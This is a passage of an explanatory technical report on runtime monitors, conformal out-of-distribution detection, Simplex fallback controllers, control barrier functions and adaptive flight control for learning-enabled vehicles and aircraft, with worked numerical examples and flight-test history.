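The objection also matters less when the learned part makes decisions from measurements. The inputs and outputs of the voltage controller and the insulin pump are numbers with physical meanings. An engineer can specify that the pump's network must give no insulin when glucose is low and falling, and a verifier can check this for every such combination of readings. These networks can also be small enough for current tools. Doctors still have to judge whether the rule is medically right, and the proof assumes that the sensor reports the true glucose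 level.

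## Can the system tell when its learned component should not be trusted?

Proofs and test results hold only as long as their assumptions do. A runtime monitor is software that checks those assumptions while the system operates. If engineers have proved a voltage controller safe for readings between two limits, one line of code can reject any reading outside them. A pedestrian detector has no such simple check because nobody can say exactly which camera images it handles well, so researchers estimate the boundary from data.

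### The network's own confidence

The cheapest monitor would be the confidence that many classifiers already report. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With two classes whose scores differ by d, the higher one gets

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A score difference of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, and a difference of 10 gives 99.995%. Training adjusts these numbers only for inputs like the training data, so they are not reliable estimates of the chance of being right on other inputs. A network of ReLU units computes a function made of many straight-line pieces. As an input moves further from the training data, the scores end up changing at a constant rate, and the difference between them usually keeps growing. An image that resembles nothing in the training set can therefore get a higher confidence than an ordinary one. The confidences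 for all classes must also add up to 1, so a traffic-sign classifier shown an advertisement must divide all its confidence among traffic signs.

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) cites evidence that networks tend to report higher confidence for correct answers than for wrong ones. Research on uncertainty quantification tries to make these values reliable, and *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) introduces the field. But many networks report no confidence at all. Cai and Koutsoukos used one that estimates the distance to the car ahead from a camera image. Its average error in testing was 0.56 metres. When they simulated heavier rain than in the training images, the error reached almost 11 metres and the car crashed, while the network kept reporting distances with no measure of confidence.

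### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

An out-of-distribution detector measures how much an input differs from the training data, without using the network's answer. SMIRK's safety cage does this with an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs images. A larger reconstruction error suggests a less familiar input, but the error threshold for raising an alarm must be chosen separately.

Conformal prediction settles this by ranking. Engineers set aside n calibration images that the autoencoder did not train on and compute the score of each. For every new image, the monitor then calculates

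p = (number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one + 1) / (n + 1)

Suppose there are 999 calibration images, and four of them score at least as high as the new one. Then p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and a monitor with a 1% threshold raises an alarm. If the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, then the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The monitor therefore raises a false alarm for one such image in a hundred. This rate holds even if the autoencoder is poor, although a poor one will miss more of the strange images.

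A false-alarm rate of one in a hundred images is far too high for a camera. At ten frames a second, the monitor checks 36,000 frames an hour and raises about 360 false alarms. The number of calibration images, n, limits how far engineers can usefully lower the threshold, because p can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1). To allow one false alarm in 1,000 hours, they would need a threshold of one in 36 million and about 36 million calibration images.

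Monitors therefore test sequences of frames. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain the usual test as a series of bets. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets on every frame that p will be small. One such bet multiplies the stake by 1/(2√p), which is 5 when p is 1%, 1 when p is 25% and a half when p is 100%. On ordinary frames p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the bet is fair and the chance of the stake ever reaching c is at most 1 in c. An alarm set to sound at 1,000 therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of ever sounding falsely. Five frames in a row with a p of 1% multiply the stake by 3,125, so the alarm can sound within half a second.

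The stake typically shrinks by about 18% on each ordinary frame. After a minute of ordinary frames, the stake would need about 76 strange frames, or more than seven seconds, to reach 1,000. Practical monitors keep the stake above a set minimum, which lets them react faster but gives up the lifetime guarantee.

### Vanderbilt's assurance monitors

Cai and Koutsoukos, who work at Vanderbilt, built such a monitor for the braking car with the camera. It works in five steps.

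1. Before use, engineers train an autoencoder on the 8,160 images that trained the distance network, and calibrate it on 2,040 others.
2. For each frame, the monitor compresses the image and rebuilds it ten times with small random variations.
3. It scores each copy by its squared difference from the original and calculates p.
4. It combines the ten values of p into one number, M, by averaging over a range of bets like the one above.
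5. It adds the logarithm of M, minus a fixed allowance of 6, to a running total that cannot fall below zero. An alarm sounds when the total passes 156.

In the simulated tests, the car approached a stopped car from about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 km/h. The training images had rain levels up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 100. Rain stayed within that range in 108 of the 200 runs and exceeded it in 92. Cai and Koutsoukos tried twelve settings of two versions of the monitor. With every setting, the monitor raised an alarm in all 92 runs with heavier rain and gave at most two false alarms in the other 108. The average delay was 12 to 21 frames, or 0.6 to 1 second, during which a car at its initial speed covers 15 to 29 metres.

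The second version replaces the autoencoder with a network that learns to map every training image close to a single point, and uses the distance from that point as the score. It takes about 2 milliseconds per frame. The autoencoder takes 37 milliseconds for ten copies and 75 for twenty, and only the first of these fits within the 50 milliseconds between frames.

These are good results for one easily visible change in a simulator, where the rain altered only the picture. By the rule of three, zero misses in 92 runs supports a miss rate below about 3%. Cai and Koutsoukos chose the thresholds by a search and do not describe a separate set of runs for it, so the results may be somewhat optimistic. The thresholds that worked in testing keep false alarms low, but the theorem does not guarantee this because the values of p are not independent. Ten rebuilt copies of one image tend to be all good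 or all bad, and successive video frames are also related. In one ordinary run, a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder rebuilt badly pushed the total up.

The monitor did less well on a harder task, flagging people in airport images from Boeing, which Koutsoukos reports in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. Its training and calibration images showed aeroplanes and ground vehicles. Given one image of a person and one of a familiar object, it rated the person as more unusual about 85% of the time. A person on the tarmac is harder to detect than heavy rain because the person changes only a small part of the image, yet the person matters more. One improvement is to weight the reconstruction error by a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that most influenced the network's answer.

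### Unfamiliar inputs that do no harm

Cai and Koutsoukos also tested the monitor on black lines that an attacker had painted on the road to mislead a self-driving network. The monitor detected the lines in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. In the other 36 runs, the monitor correctly flagged the image, but the alarm was not needed to prevent a crash.

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use cases like the following to argue that a monitor should predict danger directly. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the pole's mass. The motion became very different from anything in training, but on average the network still kept the pole up. Stronger gravity, however, caused more failures.

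One monitor uses a simulated car's last five positions to predict its next five, then finds the smallest predicted gap between the car and any obstacle. It subtracts the required distance and a margin for prediction error from this gap, and raises an alarm if the result is negative. Standard conformal prediction sets the margin just large enough to cover a chosen share, such as 90%, of the prediction errors on calibration data.

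An out-of-distribution detector is designed to raise an alarm when exchangeability fails. This monitor instead assumes exchangeability when it sets its margin. If the assumption fails, the margin is too small, and this happens in unfamiliar conditions, when the margin matters most.

### Guarantees under distribution shift

One remedy is to assume a limit on the shift. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) includes a theorem that if the probability of every event changes by at most ρ, the guarantee weakens by at most ρ, so a 90% guarantee becomes 80% after a shift of 0.1. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor for a learned controller that widens its predictions to allow for a limited shift, and triggers a safety override if the worst case in the widened range breaks a requirement. These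 methods require a known limit. Lin and colleagues estimated the shifts in their simulations and found that all of them exceeded 0.1, so no method of this kind could have given a 90% guarantee.

Another remedy is to reweight the calibration data. If rain appears in 10% of the calibration images but 40% of the images seen in use, each rainy calibration image should count four times and each dry one two-thirds of a time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, do this for rules about how a machine moves over time, estimating the weights from a limited amount of data from the new conditions. Since the weights are estimates, Jonkers and Ziegel (2026), in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, add an allowance for errors in them. Their predicted ranges widen as the shift grows and narrow as data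 accumulate. Reweighting doesn't help with snow if the calibration data contain no snowy images.

Lin and colleagues adjust the margin continuously. After each step, the monitor updates the error rate δₜ that it uses to set the margin:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target of 10%, γ is 0.005, and eₜ is 1 if the last prediction fell outside its margin and 0 if not. Each miss lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and each success raises δₜ by 0.0005. These changes balance at one miss in ten, whatever the data look like. The guarantee covers only the average over time, however, so the misses may all occur close together. For these settings, at least 90% minus 21/T of the predictions stay within their margins over T steps, which is 79.5% for a run of 200 steps and 89% for 2,100. In the simulations, the measured share of predictions within their margins dropped suddenly in difficult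 places such as sharp corners, where a driver would most want the monitor to work.

The monitor also saves situations that it predicted badly and trains extra predictors on them. The table gives results for a model car that lost 5 of its 21 laser beams, and for a racing car that trained with one other car on the track and then drove with up to five.

| Error margin | Laser beams missing: violations predicted | Alarms that were right | Five other cars: violations predicted | Alarms that were right |
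|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 100% | 82% | 71% |
| Standard | 56% | 85% | 90% | 67% |
| Limited shift | 45% | 87% | 77% | 71% |
| Adaptive | 56% | 92% | 97% | 54% |
| Adaptive, with retraining | 94% | 76% | 98% | 59% |

With the beams missing, the adaptive margin did no better than the standard one, and nearly all the improvement came from retraining. So the monitor worked best when it changed itself in service, which makes it harder to assure. The tests also gave the monitor the exact positions of the car and all obstacles, so it could not have helped with an obstacle that the sensors missed.

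Prinster and colleagues combine weights with the betting test, so that the monitor adapts to mild shifts and raises an alarm at harmful ones. Their example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A somewhat younger group of patients needs no alarm if the calibration data include many young people. A much older group may be too different for any weights to correct, and a new microbe that is severe in children changes the link between age and risk. A second test, which uses only the patients' data and not who fell ill, helps distinguish these last two cases. The method needs the true outcomes, which are available within days in a hospital but usually never for a car on the road. Prinster and colleagues also corrected their theory, because earlier versions left out a key assumption.

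*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a COVID-19 case study in which standard shift indicators flagged all eight prediction tasks, but the size of the indicators had almost no relation to how far the guarantees failed (a correlation of at most 0.19). These were not control systems, but an operator who screens a power grid with a learned tool would have the same difficulty judging whether a detected shift matters. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses a problem specific to control, in which vehicles that change their behaviour because of a safety margin may also change the errors the margin was based on, so the guarantee can lapse. It proposes limiting in advance how much the errors can change.

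### Behaviour oracles

A behaviour oracle predicts how well a component will perform in the current conditions. In Langford's dissertation, a program called Enlil builds one for an object detector. Engineers choose a condition they can simulate, such as fog, and describe it with a few parameters, such as density and intensity. Enlil adds the fog to ordinary road images, runs the detector, and measures how much its recall (the share of objects it finds) falls. It then trains a second network to predict the fog's parameters and the fall in recall from the image alone.

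Enlil uses an evolutionary search that keeps and varies the settings least like those already found, until it has equal numbers for each level of damage. Choosing settings at random would give an unbalanced training set. For lens flare on Waymo's public road images, Enlil tried 1,409 settings to build a balanced set of 1,200, while random sampling would have needed about 24,000.

Langford sorted conditions into three levels, according to whether overall recall fell by more than 5%, recall for pedestrians alone fell by more than 1%, or neither happened. The table shows how often the oracle chose the right level. KITTI is another public collection of road images.

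| Condition | Images | Overall loss | Pedestrian loss | Little effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | KITTI | 99% | 90% | 76% |
| Fog | Waymo | 98% | 81% | 76% |
| Lens flare | KITTI | 85% | 75% | 85% |
| Lens flare | Waymo | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Raindrop on the lens | KITTI | 89% | 79% | 88% |
| Raindrop on the lens | Waymo | 77% | 53% | 88% |
| Falling rain | KITTI | 90% | 73% | 27% |
| Falling rain | Waymo | 82% | 61% | 36% |

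Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The oracle is good at fog but treats most harmless rain as harmful, which would slow a car unnecessarily. Its 40% score for lens flare is more worrying, because in those cases the detector finds most objects but misses pedestrians. The figures do not show how often the oracle wrongly answered "little effect", which would be the dangerous mistake.

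An oracle of this kind also measures only how much worse the detector performs than on ordinary images. The detector already missed 30% of pedestrians and cyclists in unaltered KITTI images, yet even a perfect oracle would report little effect for those images.

### MoDALAS

Langford and colleagues put such an oracle inside a MAPE-K loop to control a rover on a building site. Engineers first write a goal model, a tree that splits broad goals, such as navigating around objects, into narrower ones that software can check. Every checkable goal has a utility function, for example one that returns 1 if the rover keeps its minimum distance from objects. The tree also lists events that threaten a goal and, for each event, a further goal that resolves it. If the detector's recall falls by 5 to 10%, the detector counts as "degraded", and the rover must slow down and keep further from objects. If recall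 falls by 10% or more, the detector counts as "compromised", and the rover must stop.

In the first scenario, a lorry raises a dust cloud as the rover approaches a worker. The oracle receives the same image as the detector and classifies the detector as degraded. The analysis software evaluates the whole goal model as one logical expression and finds that the resolving goal is not met. It picks a tactic (a stored set of actions with conditions for using it) that fits the violated goal. The planning software translates the tactic into two settings of the rover's route planner, a lower top speed and a larger minimum distance. The last step applies them when the change is safe, so that the rover does not, for instance, halt in the middle of a fast turn. When the dust settles, the oracle reports little effect on the detector, and the system restores the old settings.

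In the second scenario, sunlight reflected from a windscreen blinds the cameras, the oracle classifies the detector as compromised, and the rover's top speed becomes zero until the glare is gone.

The third scenario concerns goals that are too strict. The original model requires a friction reading of 2 newtons and a tyre pressure of 221 kilopascals, so a tiny deviation counts as a brake problem. Langford and colleagues relaxed both goals with fuzzy logic, which allows a goal to be partly met. The friction score falls from 1 at 2 newtons to 0 at 1.5, and the pressure score falls to 0 at 14 kilopascals above or below the target. In their example the scores are 0.799 and 0.95. The parent goal takes the lower score, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the rover carries on. This avoids needless stops, but the thresholds come from an expert's judgement and must be justified separately in the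 safety case.

The rover is a fifth the size of a car, and pandemic restrictions prevented a full-scale trial on a building site. The scenarios show that the chain from camera image to speed limit works. Langford and colleagues do not report how often the oracle was right on the rover or whether the changes prevented collisions. The accuracy figures for road images are the better guide. At the lowest of those accuracies, a vehicle would drive very slowly through harmless rain or at normal speed into glare that hides pedestrians.

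### What monitors miss

Oracles cover only the disturbances that engineers simulated, so one trained on fog, rain and glare has no category for mud on the lens. Simulated weather can also differ from real weather, though Langford shows a few photographs with real raindrops where the oracle correctly predicted trouble. An out-of-distribution detector could run alongside the oracle to catch conditions that nobody simulated.

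Neither monitor helps when the detector is wrong about a familiar-looking image. For example, the detector may miss a pedestrian in a dark coat on a dark street even though the autoencoder rebuilds the image well, p is unremarkable, and the oracle detects no fog.

Most of the monitors are also neural networks, often trained on the same images as the component they monitor. Cai and Koutsoukos accept that their monitor's networks may make larger errors on unfamiliar inputs. They think combining several inputs and comparing scores with calibration data reduces the problem considerably, but they leave open whether an attacker could deceive the controller and the monitor together. A safety case therefore has to treat the monitor as another learned component, with its own requirements, data and tests.

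Monitors that use other sensors can avoid some of this dependence. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) uses several monitors to check the neural network that processes an aircraft's camera images. Some of them rely on GPS and inertial sensors, which fog and glare do not affect. Software built from a formal specification and proved correct selects the monitor with the highest confidence estimate and commands the aircraft to travel at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops. The grid controller cannot halt, so an alarm is useful only if another controller can take over.

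## Can a simpler verified controller keep a learned one safe?

A monitor's alarm is useful only if the system can respond safely. One common design includes a second controller, simple enough for engineers to verify in advance, and switches to it before the learned controller can cause harm. If the switch always happens early enough, engineers don't have to verify the learned controller.

This design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s to make upgrades safe. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories that kept outdated software because one faulty change could stop production. Majority voting among three computers does not solve this. If engineers upgrade one computer, the other two outvote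 it, and if they upgrade two, a bug in the new version wins the vote. Simplex keeps a trusted controller available while the new one runs. In a demonstration, a computer balanced an upright pendulum while audience members rewrote its control software and added bugs. Their changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the argument with two programs that sort a list, one slow and verified, the other fast and unverified. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items, but not add, delete or alter them, and then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does.

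A control command is harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether it is the right one. Sha argues that it need not be right, as long as the simple controller can still recover after the machine carries it out. His example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

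Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex more broadly as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Engineers still have to verify the simple controller and the switch, and show that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt either of them or use up the computing time they need.

### The switching condition

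A system can be heading for an accident that no controller can prevent. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. It has not crashed yet, but it will. The switch therefore has to act while the fallback can still prevent the accident.

Let S be the set of states from which the fallback, if it took over now and kept control, would never let the system reach a forbidden state. Let R(x, Δ) be all the states that the system could reach from its present state x before the next check, Δ seconds later, whatever the learned controller commands. The learned controller may keep control only if

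R(x, Δ) ⊆ S

and otherwise the fallback takes over at once. Suppose the system starts in S. Each time the condition holds, the system will still be in S at the next check. The first time it fails, the system is in S because the previous check guaranteed it, so the fallback can keep it safe. The proof uses no fact about the learned controller except the physical limits on what it can command.

Take a car travelling at 20 m/s towards a fixed obstacle. The fallback brakes at 6 m/s², the switch checks every 0.1 s, and the learned controller can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². The worst it can do before the next check is accelerate throughout. The car then covers

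20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 m

and reaches 20.3 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 20.3²/(2 × 6) = 34.34 m. The fallback must therefore take over when the obstacle is closer than about 36.4 m.

Braking from 20 m/s takes 33.3 m anyway, so leaving the learned controller unverified adds only about 3 m to the handover distance. The added distance depends on how often the switch checks, and with one check per second the handover distance grows to 65.6 m. A weak fallback also increases the distance: if it could brake at only 3 m/s², it would have to take over at 70.7 m, leaving the learned controller much less road to use.

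Hobbs and colleagues also describe a less cautious rule that predicts only the result of the learned controller's latest command. If that command is to hold a steady speed, the car needs 35.3 m.

For a car and a fixed obstacle, a simple formula defines S. For more complicated machines, engineers can calculate S in advance, though the calculation may be impractical or give a set much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the switch can simulate the fallback at run time and check that it reaches a condition known to be safe, such as standing still. The longer the simulated manoeuvre, the more noise and modelling errors affect the result.

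### Control barrier functions and safety filters

Simplex replaces the learned controller's command completely, so the car goes from accelerating to braking at full power. A safety filter alters the command only as much as safety requires. It usually relies on a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the car, with distance d and speed v, engineers can use

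h = d − v²/12

which is the distance that would be left over if the car braked now. The filter accepts only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. In words, the margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what remains of it, and when it reaches zero it may not shrink at all. The system therefore cannot cross the edge of the safe set. Among the commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the learned controller asked for. In symbols, it minimises ‖u − u_L‖², where u_L is the learned controller's command. A computer can usually solve this small optimisation problem at every step.

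For the car, the condition works out as a limit on the acceleration a:

a ≤ 6 × (αh/v − 1)

The table applies it at 20 m/s with α equal to 1 per second.

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 63.3 m | 30 m | 3 m/s² (no restriction) |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 43.3 m | 10 m | −3 m/s² (moderate braking) |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² (full braking) |

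The filter intervenes earlier than the Simplex switch but more gently. With α equal to 5, the filter would not restrict the car until 39.3 m and would then have to act more sharply. In a simulated version of this problem, Hobbs and colleagues found that the filters were slightly more cautious than the switches. A real filter also needs a small extra margin because it checks the condition at intervals rather than continuously.

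Choosing h is the hard part. Engineers must show that every state in the safe set has at least one available command that meets the condition. For the car, full braking always meets it because it keeps h constant. The simpler choice h = d would not work, because the brakes change the speed first and the distance only afterwards, so the condition would contain no command for the filter to adjust.

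### Designs without a pre-verified fallback

Some machines have no simple controller that engineers can verify. For these, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the verified fallback with a stored plan that software has already checked.

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. A planner, which may also be an unverified neural network, proposes a sequence that starts with this command and ends somewhere safe. For a car, the sequence might steer to the side of the road and stop.
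3. A verified checker simulates the sequence, or calculates every state it could lead to if there are disturbances. It accepts the sequence only if all these states are allowed and the system can safely repeat the last command forever.
4. If the checker accepts the sequence, it becomes the stored plan. If not, or if the check takes too long, the old plan stays. The machine then carries out the next command in the stored plan.

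Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the learned controller and the planner do, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the checker is correct. A checker that rejected everything would satisfy this theorem too, so they also prove that the learned controller never loses control if a safe plan still exists after each of its commands, the planner always finds one, and the checker accepts every safe plan.

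In one simulated test of the design, 15 F-16 fighters had to cross a circle, guided by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands. Two aircraft collided when the networks flew without the checker, but with it all 15 crossed in a pattern like a roundabout, staying at least 1,500 feet apart. The result depends on the checker having an accurate model of the aircraft and the position of every plane.

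### Results in flight

Runtime assurance is the engineering term for any design in which a monitor overrides an unverified controller. In its best-known success, the unverified controller was a human. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

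NASA used the same idea with neural networks. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes a modified F-15 whose networks learned in flight to compensate for failures. Engineers simulated these failures by, for example, locking part of the tail at an angle. Limiters reduced the effect of wrong network commands, and the aircraft returned to its conventional control laws if any of more than a dozen measurements left its permitted range. In the stricter of two sets of limits, the altitude had to stay between 15,000 and 35,000 feet and the vertical load between −1 and 2.1 g. These fixed limits are easy to check, but engineers have to show separately that the conventional laws can recover from anywhere inside them.

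A more recent test blended the two controllers. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report 14 tests over five flights in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for research. Their software repeatedly simulates a level 180-degree turn, the fallback, and takes h to be the smallest safety margin along the way. It then sends the aircraft

(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, with λ = e^(−βh)

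where β is a positive constant. Far from any limit, λ is near 0 and the pilot has control, and at the edge λ is 1. The pilot deliberately tried to break through altitude limits, an airspace boundary and a limit of 4 g. The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and the boundary every time but exceeded the load limit by fractions of a g, because it responded to commands in a more complicated way than the model assumed. Singletary and colleagues suggest either an extra margin or a better model.

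These tests also showed some drawbacks. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control passed back and forth. The software also stepped in relatively far from the altitude floor. More abrupt handovers could reduce the bouncing, but the pilot would lose more control near the limit.

Unnecessary interventions can lead people to turn off the protection. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot thought that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. Engineers used these results to decide that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid the ground.

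Keeping a system safe can also interfere with its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports trials with randomly chosen faults in a car's high-level commands, such as which lane to take. Protecting the vehicle's motion was not enough to keep the mission on course, so the framework also checks those commands.

### Shared perception

The switches in these aircraft relied on measurements such as altitude and speed, and Auto GCAS also uses a stored map of the terrain. The driving example needs the distance to an obstacle, which may come from a learned detector. Suppose the detector overstates distances by 20%. The switch still acts at a reading of 36.4 m, but the obstacle is really 30.3 m away. The fallback brakes as designed, and the car hits the obstacle at

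√(20² − 2 × 6 × 30.3) ≈ 6 m/s

or about 22 km/h. If the reading was just above the limit at the previous check and the learned controller then accelerated, the impact speed is 8.5 m/s. If the detector misses the obstacle altogether, the switch never acts.

This dependence on the detector is the most serious weakness of Simplex for cars, because its protection against failure relies on information from the learned part most likely to fail. Delay also causes distance errors. When a car is closing on an obstacle at 20 m/s, a distance reading that is 0.3 s old is 6 m too long. Zhu, Huang and colleagues therefore argue in *Safety-Assured Design and Adaptation of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that engineers should trace errors from the sensor to the motion of the vehicle, and that worst-case computing time may matter more than the average. The Simplex layer beneath Zheng and colleagues'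 proposed design for foundation models has the same weakness.

One remedy is to give the switch its own sensors. If it uses the smaller of the distances measured by a camera and a radar, one reading that is too high does no harm, but one that is too low can make the car brake unnecessarily. The radar must still detect the obstacle, and some radars ignore stationary objects.

Another option is to build the error into the rule. If the reading may be up to 20% too high, the switch should divide it by 1.2 and so act at a reading of 43.6 m. When the reading is accurate, the car then brakes about 7 m earlier than it needs to. Engineers can correct barrier functions in a similar way, by requiring the chosen command to meet the condition for every disturbance in a stated set. The calculation can also allow for short gaps in detection. If the detector never misses an obstacle at more than four checks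 in a row, engineers can replace the 0.1 s interval with 0.5 s, and the handover moves to 48.9 m.

These corrections are only as reliable as the error limits behind them. Zheng and colleagues point to conformal bounds on perception error that vary with the system's state. A bound that covers 99% of readings would still fail at one check in a hundred, or about once every ten seconds in this example. Most such failures are harmless because no obstacle is near the handover distance. The dangerous case is a detector that keeps making the same mistake about one object, as SMIRK did with the construction worker, because that error can't be described as a short gap or by an average error rate.

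Wet roads matter here, as they do in the safety case for the brake. If the tyres can slow the car at only 4 m/s² and the fallback takes over 36.4 m from the obstacle, the car hits it at about 10 m/s. The car must therefore either measure the grip or assume the lowest grip it could encounter.

### When there is no safe state

Stopping is usually a safe fallback for a car, but not in a fast lane, and pulling over can itself do harm, as when a Cruise driverless car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. An aeroplane cannot stop, so its fallback might be to circle, which is safe only until the fuel runs out. Shields for grid control and limits on insulin dosing have the same problem, because neither the power nor the insulin can stop for long.

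When no single fallback is good enough, engineers can arrange several in stages. The car could start braking gently at 3 m/s² when the obstacle is 70.7 m away and keep full braking in reserve until 36.4 m. A false alarm at the gentle stage does little harm, and if gentle braking is not slowing the car as expected, there is still time for full braking. Each stage must leave enough room for the next. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system for avoiding mid-air collisions that evaluates nine manoeuvres. A common rule for such systems is to wait until only one manoeuvre can still prevent a collision, then start it just before it is too late.

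Fallbacks can also conflict with each other. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and cross an airspace boundary, one design avoids the ground first and may then cross the boundary. A single system that handles both dangers together could find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to build. ASTM International's standard for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft allows several recovery functions.

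### Harm from frequent switching

A switch that returns control to the learned controller as soon as the danger has passed may have to give it back to the fallback a moment later. Rapid alternation wears out brakes and motors and can interrupt other equipment. It can also destabilise the machine, even if each controller is stable on its own, because each may undo what the other has done. The basic Simplex proof still covers the safety limit, since the fallback can recover every time it takes over, but it does not cover wear, passenger comfort or the effect on the driver behind.

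Engineers can require a larger margin for returning control to the learned controller than for taking it away. They can also blend the two controllers' commands, though blending can still leave some oscillation, as in the VISTA tests. Another option is to latch the fallback, keeping it in control until a stated condition is met. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft's path is clear of the ground. Other systems wait for a person to assess the problem, which prevents rapid switching but may leave the machine on its fallback for a long time.

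## What becomes of the safety argument when the system changes itself?

Engineers can trust a fallback controller and its switching rule partly because nobody changes them after verification. But some systems adjust their own control settings while they run, so the tests and proofs in the safety case may apply to settings no longer in use. Aircraft engineers faced this problem in the 1960s, decades before neural networks were used in flight.

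### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA flew from 1959 to 1968, reaching altitudes of up to 354,200 feet. At that height the air is too thin for the tail to have much effect. Minutes later, on the way down, the same tail movement turns the aircraft sharply. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had a controller called the MH-96 that adjusted itself to such changes in flight, although it was not trained on data. It compared the aircraft's rotation with the rotation the pilot had asked for, multiplied the difference by a number called the gain, and moved the tail by the resulting amount. If the gain is too low, the aircraft responds sluggishly, and if it is too high, the tail overcorrects and the aircraft oscillates. The MH-96 therefore raised its gain until a slight oscillation appeared and was designed to hold it there.

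NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers 65 flights with the MH-96 adaptive controller. The MH-96 damped the aircraft's swings during re-entry better than the fixed controllers in the other two X-15s, but its gain often strayed from the intended value. Slack in the control linkage delayed the drop in gain during re-entry. A large command could also drive the electronics to their limit, which hid the small oscillation that was supposed to trigger a reduction in gain. The gain then rose further, and the tail swung back and forth as fast as its actuators could move it. Because the same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, a pitch command could use up all the available roll control. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

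On 15 November 1967, a minute after launch, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Barshi, Statler and Orr describe what followed in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. Warning lights came on and the aircraft drifted off its heading. The pilot, Michael Adams, had switched his main attitude instrument to a rarely used mode, and the evidence suggests he later responded to it as if it were in normal mode. Ground control told him he was in good shape, and 36 seconds later he reported a spin. He came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into its oscillation, and 17 seconds after that the aircraft began to break up. Adams was killed.

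Many engineers have blamed the adaptive controller for the crash. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight with a reconstructed MH-96 and an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted, dived and spun much as the real one had. A modern adaptive controller, designed with a stability proof, recovered from the same failure, and they concluded that with such a controller every X-15 flight would have been safe. But they had no recorded data from the flight, and the 80% loss was their stand-in for the electrical fault. Their simulated aircraft also never left the spin, whereas Adams's did. Their 2010 article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, is more cautious and describes how events "might have led" to the crash.

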